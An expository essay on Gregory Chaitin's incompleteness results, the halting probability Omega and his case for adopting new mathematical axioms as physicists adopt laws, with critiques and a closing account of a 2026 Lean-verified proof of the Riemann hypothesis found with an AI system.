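# Gregory Chaitin on new axioms, creativity and whether mathematics can be mechanized

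## What Chaitin proved about the limits of axioms

Gregory Chaitin (born 1947) is a mathematician and a founder of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In *Philosophical Mathematics*, Chaitin (2023) says that three people came to this idea around 1965: Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, Ray Solomonoff in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Chaitin himself, then an undergraduate in New York. He says that only he thought it had something to do with the limits of proof. From his theorems he concludes that no fixed set of axioms can capture mathematics and that mathematicians should be more willing to add new ones. He also thinks the theorems bear on whether computers can be mathematically creative.

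### Hilbert's programme and its defeat

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, and a theorem is anything that follows from the axioms by fixed rules of inference. Early in the twentieth century, the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to create a formal axiomatic system for all of mathematics, which would be one set of axioms and rules written in an artificial language so exact that a mechanical procedure could check any proof. He wanted the system to be consistent, so that nobody could prove both a statement and its negation, and complete, so that every meaningful statement or its negation could be proved. His aim was to make the foundations of mathematics certain, and he did not expect mathematicians to use the system in their daily work.

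Such a system would have made mathematicians unnecessary, at least in principle, and Chaitin (1997) explains why in *The Limits of Mathematics*. If a machine can check proofs, it can also go through every string of symbols in order of length, keep the strings that are valid proofs, and print what each one proves. It would eventually print every theorem, so to settle a question one would only have to wait until either the statement or its negation appeared. This would take no thought, but the wait would be absurdly long because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length.

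In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that Hilbert's goal was impossible. For any consistent system that covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, Gödel constructed an arithmetical statement that amounts to "this statement is unprovable". A proof of it within the system would make the system inconsistent, so there is no such proof, and the statement is therefore true. Logicians call this gap incompleteness. A statement is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

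Alan Turing approached the question through computation five years later. He proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Incompleteness follows, because if a system with only true theorems could always prove either that a given program halts or that it does not, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by listing the system's theorems.

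Chaitin has a short proof of Turing's theorem that uses program length. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program halts. Then one could write a program that takes a number N, finds all the halting programs of up to N characters, runs them, and joins their outputs into one. Writing down N takes about log₁₀ N digits (seven, if N is a million), and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large N the program is therefore much shorter than N characters, so its own output would have to be one of the pieces it joins. But the joined output is longer than any of its pieces, so no algorithm can decide halting.

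### Elegant programs

If a formal axiomatic system is a program that prints theorems, one can measure its length in bits. Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, called this measure "quite crude". It is roughly proportional to the number of pages a textbook needs to set out the system's alphabet, grammar, axioms and rules.

The same measure applies to any other object. The program-size complexity of X, written H(X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs X. A short program can print any number of digits of π, so the first million digits have very low complexity. Chaitin (2006) points out in *The Limits of Reason* that the shortest program for a million digits with no pattern is little more than the word "print" followed by the digits. Most strings are incompressible in this way. The exact value of H depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts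 it by no more than a constant, because a fixed-length prefix can make one machine imitate another.

Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language gives the same output. Every output has at least one elegant program, so there are infinitely many elegant programs. Yet a single formal axiomatic system whose theorems are true can prove only finitely many programs elegant. In his 1996 lecture *Elegant Lisp Programs*, Chaitin proves this for his own dialect of LISP, a programming language built from nested lists of symbols, and measures program length in characters.

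If a system's theorem-lister is 1,000 characters long, wrapping Chaitin's 410-character search routine around it gives a program of 1,410 characters. This program first calculates its own length by measuring the theorem-lister and adding 410. It then runs the theorem-lister for longer and longer stretches, looking for a theorem that a specific program of more than 1,410 characters is elegant. When it finds one, it runs that program and outputs the result.

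Now suppose the search succeeds and finds a program of 1,500 characters. The system has then proved that no shorter program can produce the same output. But the search program, which has only 1,410 characters, has just produced it. Since the theorems are assumed to be true, the search can never succeed, and the system cannot prove that any program of more than 1,410 characters is elegant. It can therefore prove only finitely many programs elegant, because there are only finitely many up to that length. For a theorem-lister of N characters the limit is N + 410, so a longer one may raise the limit but cannot remove it.

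The argument derives from G. G. Berry's paradox about the first number that nobody can name in under a billion words, even though that description names it in far fewer. It uses less self-reference than Gödel's argument because the program has to contain only its own length, which is a short number. Chaitin had the argument in 1970, with an unknown constant c in place of the 410. The programming took him another quarter of a century. Because a program that lists theorems never stops, he had to add to LISP a way to run a program under a time limit and collect whatever it had printed by then.

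Similar reasoning gives the better-known version of the theorem, from the 1970s, which states that a system of N bits cannot prove that any particular object has a program-size complexity greater than N + c. A string generated by somewhat more than N + c coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, but nobody can prove this within the system.

### The halting probability

Chaitin is prouder of a result about a single number, Ω (Omega). Choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit, and ask how likely it is to halt. A program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the answer is

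Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

The programs have to be self-delimiting, which means that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one. Otherwise the sum would be infinite, and Chaitin had to rebuild his theory around this condition in 1974 before he could define Ω. He gives the example of a computer on which only three programs halt: 110, 11100 and 11110. Their probabilities are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, so Ω is 3/16, or 0.0011 in binary.

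For a general-purpose computer, no program can calculate Ω in full, because the first N bits would settle the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. At stage K, the procedure runs every program of up to K bits for K seconds and adds up the probabilities of those that have halted. These sums rise towards Ω. Once the sum agrees with Ω in its first N bits, no other program of N bits or fewer can halt, since it would add at least 2^(−N) and push the sum past Ω. On the toy computer, the first three bits are 001, and the sum reaches 0.001 once program 110 has halted. No other program of up to three bits will halt, because Ω would then be at least 0.010, and it is smaller than that.

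The first N bits of Ω must therefore be nearly incompressible. Anyone who had them could list the outputs of all the halting programs of up to N bits, but no program of that size can produce that list. On the machine Chaitin designed, the instructions for making the list from the first N bits take 8,000 bits, so H of the first N bits is greater than N − 8,000.

If a small axiom system proved the values of a great many bits of Ω, the program that lists its theorems would be a short description of those bits, and they have no short description. So an N-bit system can determine at most N + c bits of Ω, wherever they lie in the expansion. For Chaitin's machine, c is 15,328. The only way to get more bits is to add them, or something equally complex, as axioms. Chaitin likes to say that these bits are "true for no reason". He also translated them into arithmetic by writing out an equation in whole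 numbers, two hundred pages long with some 17,000 variables, that has finitely many solutions if a chosen bit of Ω is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1.

The bound allows ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory from which almost all ordinary mathematics follows, to determine a few bits. How many depends on the computer. Solovay (1999), in *A Version of Ω for which ZFC cannot Predict a Single Bit*, constructed a universal computer for which ZFC determines none. If a program begins with 0, this computer drops the 0 and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. If a program begins with 1, the computer searches the theorems of ZFC for a statement that a particular bit of its own Ω has a particular value. If it finds one, it waits until the running sum enters a narrow range in which the bit has that value. Then it halts on one extra program, whose probability equals the width of the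 range. This pushes Ω out of the range and makes the prediction false.

Any such theorem of ZFC would therefore be false, so there is none, provided that ZFC never proves that a program halts when it runs for ever. Chaitin's own bound needs the same proviso. Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, extended this result to every random number that a program can approach from below, as the running sums approach Ω. Each is the halting probability of some universal computer for which ZFC can prove at most the opening run of 1s. The digits one can prove therefore depend on how one describes the number as well as on the number itself.

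### Does the size of a system measure its strength?

In 1982 Chaitin wrote that he would like to be able to say that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. This idea, which popular accounts repeated, suggests that the number of bits in a system's axioms measures the system's power. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that the facts gave this reading little support. He pointed to an infinite series of ever stronger theories of arithmetic that all have the same limit on provable complexity, and added that nobody knew whether set theory had a higher limit than elementary arithmetic.

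Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, went further and called the reading false. A huge, patternless selection of equations of the form n = n has enormous complexity as a set of axioms, but every equation in it follows from the single short axiom that everything equals itself. Similarly, adding to a system a definition that names a random million-digit number makes the system far longer, but it proves nothing new about anything it could already discuss. Solovay's measure of size avoids the problem with definitions by counting only the bits needed to describe a system's arithmetical theorems, but Raatikainen gives a counterexample to this measure too. A very weak arithmetic can be extended with a finite list of true statements that certain programs never halt. With the right list, its limit on provable complexity exceeds that of second-order arithmetic,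 a system strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, even though the extended system still proves hardly any mathematics.

The N + c in Chaitin's theorem is only an upper bound. Raatikainen shows that a system's actual limit depends on the first program, in the chosen numbering of programs, that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts. By choosing the numbering, he can reduce the limit to zero for ZFC and every weaker sound system of arithmetic, or make it arbitrarily large. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, does the same for Ω, using a numbering under which a system of the smallest possible size determines a vast number of digits. He grants that such numberings are bizarre, but denies that any numbering is the natural one.

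This last objection seems weaker than the others. The theorem already lets c vary with the machine, and in the bizarre cases c is gigantic. But a ceiling of N + c gives little information about a system much smaller than c, and even for Chaitin's own machine c is not negligible. It is 15,328 bits, or 1,916 characters of LISP at eight bits a character, so for a system that takes 2,000 characters to state, c makes up about half the ceiling.

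Chaitin has also called his work the strongest possible version of Gödel's theorem, and Raatikainen is plainly right to disagree. An oracle for the halting problem, an imagined device that always determines correctly whether a program halts, would let us compute every bit of Ω but not decide in general whether a program halts on infinitely many inputs.

The argument over interpretation has continued. *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Porter, 2021) examined a new strategy for vindicating Chaitin's claims about the source and scope of incompleteness, based on later refinements of the theorem. Nobody in the dispute denies the theorems, and Raatikainen calls the one about complexity interesting but "widely misunderstood". On Chaitin's machine, a system that determines a million bits of Ω must contain at least 984,672 bits, though a system of that size is not guaranteed to determine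 them.

The "twenty-pound theorem" is the less precise half of the slogan. Its weight has to mean the complexity that the theorem ascribes to some object, not the theorem's length, because a very short sentence can ascribe enormous complexity and even the simplest axioms yield theorems of any length. The bound gives no weight to a theorem about prime numbers that mentions neither program size nor Ω.

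## Chaitin's case for doing mathematics more like physics

Few mathematicians care about the bits of Ω. In his lecture *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin (1996) admitted that he did not know why anybody would try to determine them. But he thinks they should affect how mathematicians treat ordinary problems. Physicists adopt a new law when it explains a great deal and no experiment contradicts it, and he wants mathematicians to adopt new axioms on similar grounds.

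### The argument in five steps

Put together from his lectures and papers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any set of axioms carries a limited amount of information. Mathematicians accept axioms because they are simple and believable, so the sets they use are short. Mathematical truth as a whole, according to Chaitin (1999), in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, is an infinite amount of information.
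2. Some truths cannot be compressed into anything simpler than themselves. The bits of Ω are his main example, since N bits of axioms determine at most N + c of them.
3. To get more information out of a set of axioms, mathematicians therefore sometimes have to put more in.
4. Nobody can prove a new axiom. If it had a proof, as Chaitin pointed out in *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis* in 2003, it would be a theorem.
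5. The grounds for accepting a new axiom must therefore be either direct mathematical intuition or the value of its consequences. Physicists already judge their postulates by their consequences.

Chaitin's phrase "true for no reason" belongs to step 2. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that whatever is true is true for a reason, and in mathematics the reason is a proof. One can always take the value of a bit of Ω as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, but Chaitin calls this cheating in *Number and Randomness* (1992) because it involves no reasoning. He compares the bits to coin tosses, because knowing the first thousand does not help with the next one, although one can prove that half are 1s in the long run. "True for no reason" is a little misleading, since which programs halt determines every bit, but the bits have no derivation from anything simpler.

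Chaitin's comparison of mathematics with physics depends on his view that to understand something is to compress it, which he argues for in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (2002). A scientific theory is like a program that calculates observations, and a set of axioms is like a program that prints theorems. A table of the planets' positions for every night of the year is long, but a small program using Newton's laws can reproduce it. Nobody can do the same for a year's results from a fair roulette wheel. If the shortest program that reproduces the data is as long as the data, the theory explains nothing. Chaitin found this idea in the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), where Leibniz points out that some rule will fit any set of points if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated.

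A physical theory also has to agree with observations that its author did not choose. Chaitin describes computations as the mathematician's experiments, because someone who conjectures that all whole numbers have some property can test it on billions of them. He puts mathematics and physics at different points on a continuum that runs from rough plausibility arguments to rigorous proofs, with absolute certainty as a limit that nobody reaches.

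### Where new mathematical knowledge comes from

When somebody asked Chaitin why he wanted to call the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, an axiom instead of a hypothesis, he replied that the name was beside the point. He wanted to know where new mathematical knowledge comes from, by which he means knowledge that nobody can deduce from what is already known. His 2003 paper lists three sources:

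- mathematical intuition and imagination, which gave mathematicians the square root of −1
- conjectures based on computational evidence, which explain the results of calculations
- principles that are rich in consequences, which explain other theorems

A footnote adds a possible fourth source: statements that have only a tiny probability of being false. The software package Mathematica, for example, used a fast test for prime numbers that could give a wrong answer but hardly ever would.

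Computational evidence can mislead. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that a formula called the logarithmic integral always gives a larger number than the count of primes up to x, and every calculation agreed with him. J. E. Littlewood then proved that the conjecture fails somewhere, without finding a case. Stanley Skewes showed that the first failure comes before 10^(10^(10^34)), a number so large that it seemed possible nobody would ever see a counterexample. Chaitin tells this story but denies that it undermines mathematical experiment.

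Chaitin's safeguard is that a mathematician who adopts an axiom for its usefulness must be ready to say "I goofed!" and remove it, as physicists did when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Every theorem that depended on the axiom would then lose its proof. He also wants mathematicians to be slow to adopt axioms. In 1982 he said that failing for two months to prove a statement is not enough reason to add it as an axiom. He thinks an axiom must be useful and also have a large amount of evidence that it is correct.

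### Gödel, Lakatos and Tymoczko

Chaitin found support for this view in Gödel, whom he quotes at length in 1982 and again in *Philosophical Mathematics*. In a 1944 essay on Bertrand Russell's logic, Gödel took up Russell's comparison of axioms to laws of nature and of the elementary truths of arithmetic to sense perceptions. An axiom does not have to be self-evident, because it can be justified by the elementary truths that mathematicians can deduce from it. Gödel added that some old problems may remain unsolved because nobody has yet found the axioms needed to solve them.

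Gödel's 1947 essay on Cantor's continuum problem, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, gives a more exact test. He proposed to judge an axiom by its "success", or fruitfulness, and especially by its "verifiable" consequences. Mathematicians can prove these results without the axiom, but the proofs are much simpler and easier to find with it. The axiom may also combine many separate proofs into one. His example was the real numbers. Number theorists use them to prove facts about whole numbers, and can often confirm these facts later by elementary methods. He thought an axiom might one day have so many verifiable consequences that mathematicians would have to accept it as physicists accept a well-established theory, whether or not it seemed necessary in itself.

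Gödel's test is stricter than the third item on Chaitin's list. Having many consequences cannot by itself count in an axiom's favour, because an axiom that contradicts the others implies, together with them, every statement. Gödel avoids this problem by asking for consequences that one can check without relying on the axiom. Chaitin needs a similar safeguard, which he gets by requiring evidence as well as usefulness.

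The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the position its name when he called mathematics "quasi-empirical". Thomas Tymoczko, also a philosopher, reprinted Lakatos's essay in the anthology *New Directions in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, along with two by Chaitin. Tymoczko thought the collection represented a new school alongside the three traditional ones, which based mathematics on formal rules, logic or mental construction. Chaitin thinks the essays support treating mathematics as a branch of physics, but concedes that their authors might not agree. He takes "quasi-empirical" to mean that pure mathematics "ain't that different from physics". He says he came to this view against his will, having started with the common belief among mathematicians that they study a timeless world of ideas.

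Gödel never gave up that belief. He thought whole numbers were as real as tables and chairs, and concluded that mathematicians could investigate them by induction, as scientists investigate physical objects. He considered fruitfulness a second, "only probable" criterion of truth, alongside intuition. In *It's Not All in the Numbers*, a Simply Charly interview from about 2007, Chaitin described Gödel's faith that intuition and creativity have no limit, and that mathematicians could therefore eventually settle any important question, if necessary by adding axioms.

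Chaitin trusts intuition less than Gödel did. He says he does not believe in self-evident truths, that neither mathematics nor physics gives absolute truth, and that he is no longer sure the whole numbers exist. Still, he wrote in 2002 that only intuition can create new ideas and more powerful formal systems. He treats it mainly as a source of proposals, which may turn out to be wrong, while Gödel also trusted it to show that some of them are true.

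### From limits to openness

In the late 1990s Chaitin called his books *The Limits of Mathematics* and *The Unknowable*. Mullin's notice, one of two short ones collected by Calude and Mullin in *The Unknowable in Math Rev & Zbl Math*, describes the second book as a study of the limits of logic and concludes that mathematics can have no "theory of everything". In the same year, Chaitin told an audience in Massachusetts that his results were "much too pessimistic". Taken at face value, they suggested that nobody could do mathematics, yet mathematicians were making much progress. He asked for positive results that would explain this progress.

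By 2023 Chaitin had come to read Gödel's theorem optimistically. In *Philosophical Mathematics*, he writes that people usually take it pessimistically, but it also shows that mathematics is not a closed system and offers unlimited scope for imagination and creativity. He now describes the world of mathematical ideas as still being born. His examples are Georg Cantor, who invented an endless series of infinite numbers, Leonhard Euler, who kept producing new mathematics after he went blind, and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found astonishing formulas with no idea of what a proof was. With metabiology, his model of evolution, Chaitin also tries to turn incompleteness into an account of creativity.

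Chaitin's later, hopeful reading relied on the same theorems and was not entirely new. In Vienna in 1991 he had already said that nobody should take the randomness he had found in arithmetic as a reason for pessimism. But the later reading claims more than the theorems prove. Although they show that every formal axiomatic system leaves room for new axioms, they do not show that finding a worthwhile one takes imagination, or even that a larger system will prove anything mathematicians want to know.

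### Does adding information help?

Chaitin came across this difficulty in 1982, when he described three axioms, each about N bits long, that would each settle the halting problem for every program shorter than N bits. The first states how many of these programs halt, the second identifies the one that runs longest before halting, and the third gives the first N bits of Ω. Each would be powerful in principle, because many famous conjectures amount to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never halts. But deducing anything from these axioms means running programs for so long that no computable function of N gives an upper limit on the time. He concluded that the "ideal, perfect mathematical axiom is in fact useless". Mathematicians have to trade the number of bits they assume against the length of their proofs.

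Tossing a coin is a much easier way to get new information. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) works out what one can do with it. One can toss a coin n times, record the results as a string of n bits, and then add to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, the statement that this string has a program-size complexity of at least n − 1,000. The probability that the statement is false is less than 2^(−1000), which is negligible in practice. For large n, Chaitin's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the statement, so adding it as an axiom enlarges the system.

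It will also almost certainly not help with any problem chosen in advance. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if Peano arithmetic cannot prove a statement, the probability of drawing an axiom that proves it is also at most 2^(−1000). If more than one string in 2^1000 gave such an axiom, Peano arithmetic could have proved the statement on its own. Peano arithmetic can prove that at most one string in 2^1000 is less complex than its axiom says, so it could prove that at least one of the helpful strings is complex enough. Each helpful string's axiom implies the statement, so the statement would follow whichever string that was. Repeating the coin tosses does not help, because the total risk of drawing a false axiom still limits the chance of success.

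Random axioms may make some proofs much shorter. The argument just given replaces one random choice with a proof that goes through a huge number of cases, so its length can grow exponentially. If there were always a way to avoid such growth, two classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, would be the same, but complexity theorists expect them to differ. The proof of this implication uses a different kind of random axiom. To check that two descriptions of a polynomial agree, it tests them at a random point and assumes that if they agree there, they agree everywhere, which is true for most points.

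The result is very different if someone chooses the first n-bit string, in dictionary order, whose complexity is at least n. For some constant c, adding an axiom that identifies this string as the first such string lets Peano arithmetic prove that each non-halting program of up to n − c bits never halts. Every earlier string has a program of fewer than n bits, so one can run all such programs until they have produced every earlier string. Any program of up to n − c bits that is still running at that point will never halt.

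Most other incompressible strings have no such power. For any statement that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, one can choose a great majority of the strings of every length and add true axioms about their complexity without making the statement provable. Even axioms about the special strings no longer prove every true statement that a given program never halts if they understate the strings' complexity by a suitable multiple of log n.

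This is a more direct problem for step 3 than Raatikainen's examples of long but weak systems. The special string and a typical coin-toss string of the same length have nearly the same complexity, and their axioms have the same form. But the special string's axiom settles a vast number of questions, while the other almost certainly settles none that anyone had asked. The amount of information added cannot explain the difference. The special string is not a practical alternative either, since an algorithm that found it for every n would solve the halting problem, and its axiom requires the same hopeless wait as the three from 1982.

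If a coin can supply unlimited new information, a creative axiom must do more than add what the old axioms lacked. It must bear on questions that mathematicians already care about and answer them with proofs short enough to find. Gödel's test comes close to this, because an axiom does better on it by making known results easier to prove. The creative step may also be a new concept. The mathematician Françoise Chaitin-Chatelin pointed out to Chaitin that mathematicians already judge concepts such as the square root of −1 by their fruitfulness. She also insisted that his definition of a formal axiomatic system assumes a fixed language in which no new concepts can appear, which Chaitin conceded was an "extremely embarrassing hidden assumption".

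Program-size complexity cannot identify a creative axiom in this sense. It ignores how long a computation takes, and Chaitin believes that including time would destroy the theory. The theorems give him a reason to look for new axioms, but he has to rely on the kind of judgement Gödel described to choose among them.

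## Whether ordinary mathematics needs new axioms

Most mathematicians have no reason to judge new axioms unless the old ones fail to settle questions they care about. In his 1994 draft of *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin listed questions for future research, including how often an interesting or natural question is independent of the usual axioms. He suspected that the answer was "Quite often!" His critics accept his theorems but think that incompleteness rarely affects the questions mathematicians ask, and that an unsolved problem usually needs more work rather than new axioms.

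### How common is incompleteness?

The logician Torkel Franzén made the critics' case in *Gödel's Theorem* (2005). He argued that neither Gödel's unprovable statements nor Chaitin's, which are about program sizes and the digits of Ω, show that a system leaves open any question mathematicians already wanted to answer. When Franzén wrote, nobody had shown that any famous open problem about whole numbers was independent of ZFC.

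Counting sentences does not show how often incompleteness affects questions that interest somebody. For any sentence X, "0 = 0 or X" is provable, and if U is independent, so is "U, and (0 = 0 or X)". Each pattern adds a fixed number of symbols to X, so these constructions alone are enough to keep both provable and independent sentences a sizeable share of all sentences as the length grows.

In "Does mathematics need new axioms?" (2000), an exchange with Harvey Friedman, Penelope Maddy and John Steel, the logician Solomon Feferman saw no practical need for new axioms to settle open problems about whole numbers or finite arrangements. He thought the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that mathematicians just have to work harder with the axioms they have. He also argued that the mathematics used in natural science needs little more than the strength of Peano arithmetic, which is far weaker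 than ZFC.

The other three were more favourable to new axioms. Steel defended large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist, because they answer questions about sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open. Maddy, a philosopher, thought set theorists should judge an axiom by whether it serves the aims of their subject. Friedman agreed with Feferman that mathematicians had so far managed without new axioms, but expected this to change once logicians found unprovable statements that were concrete enough.

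Chaitin conceded part of Feferman's point in 1994. He said that mathematicians had begun to work more like experimental scientists because of the computer, not because of Gödel's theorem or his own. He thought the theorems gave some justification for what they were already doing.

### Concrete statements that need stronger axioms

In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement about finite sets that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it refers to neither logic nor computation. It strengthens a theorem by Frank Ramsey. For any chosen size, if N is large enough and every pair of numbers from 1 to N is coloured red or blue, some subset of that size has pairs all of the same colour. Paris and Harrington also required the subset to have at least as many members as its smallest number, so {3, 7, 10} qualifies but {5, 8, 9} does not. Their full statement covers groups of any size and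 any number of colours.

A short argument using infinite sets proves that a large enough N always exists. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this because the required N grows too fast. But ZFC can, so the example shows only that mathematicians sometimes need more than Peano arithmetic, and they had long been using more.

A recent example involves much stronger axioms. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes the Laver function, which takes a few lines of code to define. Its first four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. Richard Laver proved that the function always has a value by assuming I3, one of the strongest large cardinal axioms known. Renrui Qi has now proved, also assuming I3, that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the function always has a value. Qi's theorem leaves open whether ZFC can.

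Friedman wanted concrete statements that ZFC itself could not prove. He considered 6,561 statements of the same form: for any two functions of a certain kind on the whole numbers, there are three infinite sets that satisfy two simple conditions on how the sets and their images under the functions overlap. Weak axioms are enough to prove or refute all but twelve, which are versions of a single statement. Friedman proved that statement using large cardinals called Mahlo cardinals, and showed that ZFC cannot prove it if the assumption that those cardinals exist is consistent in a suitable sense.

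This is better evidence for new axioms than a statement about Ω, because Friedman classified a whole family of statements instead of encoding a logical paradox in a single statement. But he was looking for incompleteness when he chose the family. Chaitin's suspicion was about questions mathematicians had asked for other reasons, and his main example was the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a candidate axiom

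The Riemann zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros control how evenly the primes are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis means that the number of primes up to x differs from the logarithmic integral by not much more than √x.

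An equivalent version of the Riemann hypothesis uses no complex numbers. It concerns the whole numbers up to n that are not divisible by any square larger than 1. Some of these have an even number of prime factors, and the rest have an odd number. The hypothesis is that the size of the difference between the two counts grows no faster than n^(1/2 + ε), however small the positive number ε is. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails in n coin tosses would behave in much the same way. Chaitin, who said he was no expert on the problem, suggested in 2003 that this similarity might lead to a proof based on randomness.

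In the same paper, Chaitin named the Riemann hypothesis and P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the difficulty of computation, as the two best candidates for new axioms. Many theorems follow from the Riemann hypothesis, and he thought the evidence from calculations was strong enough that a physicist would consider the hypothesis verified. He had suspected since 1994 that it was independent of the usual axioms and that nobody could prove its independence.

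His reason, which he credits to the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, is that a proof of independence would show that the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, some zero would be in the wrong place, and a computer could confirm this by calculating how many zeros lie inside a small loop around that point. The count must be a whole number, so a good enough approximation would determine it exactly, and the calculation would amount to a disproof from very weak axioms. So if the usual axioms cannot disprove the hypothesis, no zero is in the wrong place.

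Chaitin concluded that the need for a new axiom would remain a matter of faith, and that mathematicians would never be convinced. This goes too far, because an independence proof can use stronger assumptions than the system it is about. A proof about ZFC must do so. Proving that ZFC leaves any statement undecided also proves that ZFC is consistent, and Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove this. Assuming only that ZFC is consistent, mathematicians could have learnt both that the Riemann hypothesis was true and that ZFC could not prove it. They already know that the Paris–Harrington statement is true and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

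A conjecture closely related to the Riemann hypothesis shows the danger of his proposal. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that the difference between the even and odd counts is smaller than √n for every n greater than 1. Calculations confirmed this for billions of values, and it would have implied the Riemann hypothesis and all its consequences, so it did well on both of Chaitin's criteria, evidence and usefulness. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it, without finding a specific n for which it fails. Adopting it as an axiom would therefore have made mathematics inconsistent.

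Mathematicians proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". This let them explore the hypothesis's consequences without committing themselves to it.

### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. By his own account, he chose the approach, which derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogous result in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Claude then worked out much of the argument in automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, an area he had not mastered. He released only computer code, about 17 million lines, because he did not yet understand the proof well enough to write it up properly.

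The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check can still mislead people if the code proves the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a week before the release, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

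This was not a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

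Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from his own checks. He also ran six checkers on a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted on 25 November, and all six accepted it. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, so theorems that assumed either hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

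An explanation for human readers is taking longer. Rubinstein's working guide of 22 November, written with the help of three AI systems, has 265 pages. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. Chaitin said in 1994 that a short proof is certainly better than none, but that he was not sure "a thousand page proof helps too much". His doubt applies to what people learn from this proof, but the hypothesis is true either way and nobody needs to adopt it as an axiom.

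### Which axioms did the proof use?

Lean allows its users to declare any statement an axiom, so the checkers had to make sure that the code did not simply assume the Riemann hypothesis or some unproved step towards it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorem depends on only three axioms, all of them standard in Lean:

- propositional extensionality, by which two statements that imply each other are equal
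- choice, which picks an element from any non-empty type (Lean's counterpart of a set)
- quotient soundness, by which related objects become equal when one groups them into classes

None of these axioms is about prime numbers or the zeta function. But Lean's built-in rules also carry assumptions, and together with these axioms they are stronger than ZFC. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean has the same theorems in second-order arithmetic as ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. Second-order arithmetic is a language for whole numbers and sets of them, and it can express the Riemann hypothesis. Strongly inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large to reach by ZFC's methods of building bigger sets from smaller ones. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that even one exists.

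The Lean proof therefore shows that ZFC plus some inaccessible cardinals proves the hypothesis. James Hanson pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, that finitely many of these cardinals are enough. The proof does not by itself show that ZFC alone is enough. *"Mere" correctness of a proof*, a 2018 message to the logicians' mailing list FOM, had already pointed out that even an unintelligible AI proof would show that the proof assistant's own logic can prove the hypothesis. It added that nobody had ruled out the hypothesis being independent of ZFC.

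Counting how many levels of Lean's hierarchy a proof uses is unlikely to settle the matter. Carneiro (2026) showed in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that Lean's logic with just two levels and the rule that every statement is either true or false can prove that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, which ZF itself cannot prove.

Chaitin's 1994 suspicion would be correct if ZFC turned out to be too weak, but that seems very unlikely. The proof belongs to number theory, whose methods do not normally need large cardinals, and Lean makes its stronger logic available whether or not a proof needs it. Similarly, the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used machinery that assumed inaccessible cardinals, but a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) notes that the argument needs much less, and that many people suspect Peano arithmetic is enough.

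Whether the hypothesis is true is a separate question, which a Lean proof settles as long as Lean's logic is consistent. If there were a misplaced zero, a calculation could expose it and Lean could verify that calculation, so Lean would prove both the hypothesis and its negation. Chaitin's argument about independence also relies on the fact that a calculation could expose a misplaced zero.

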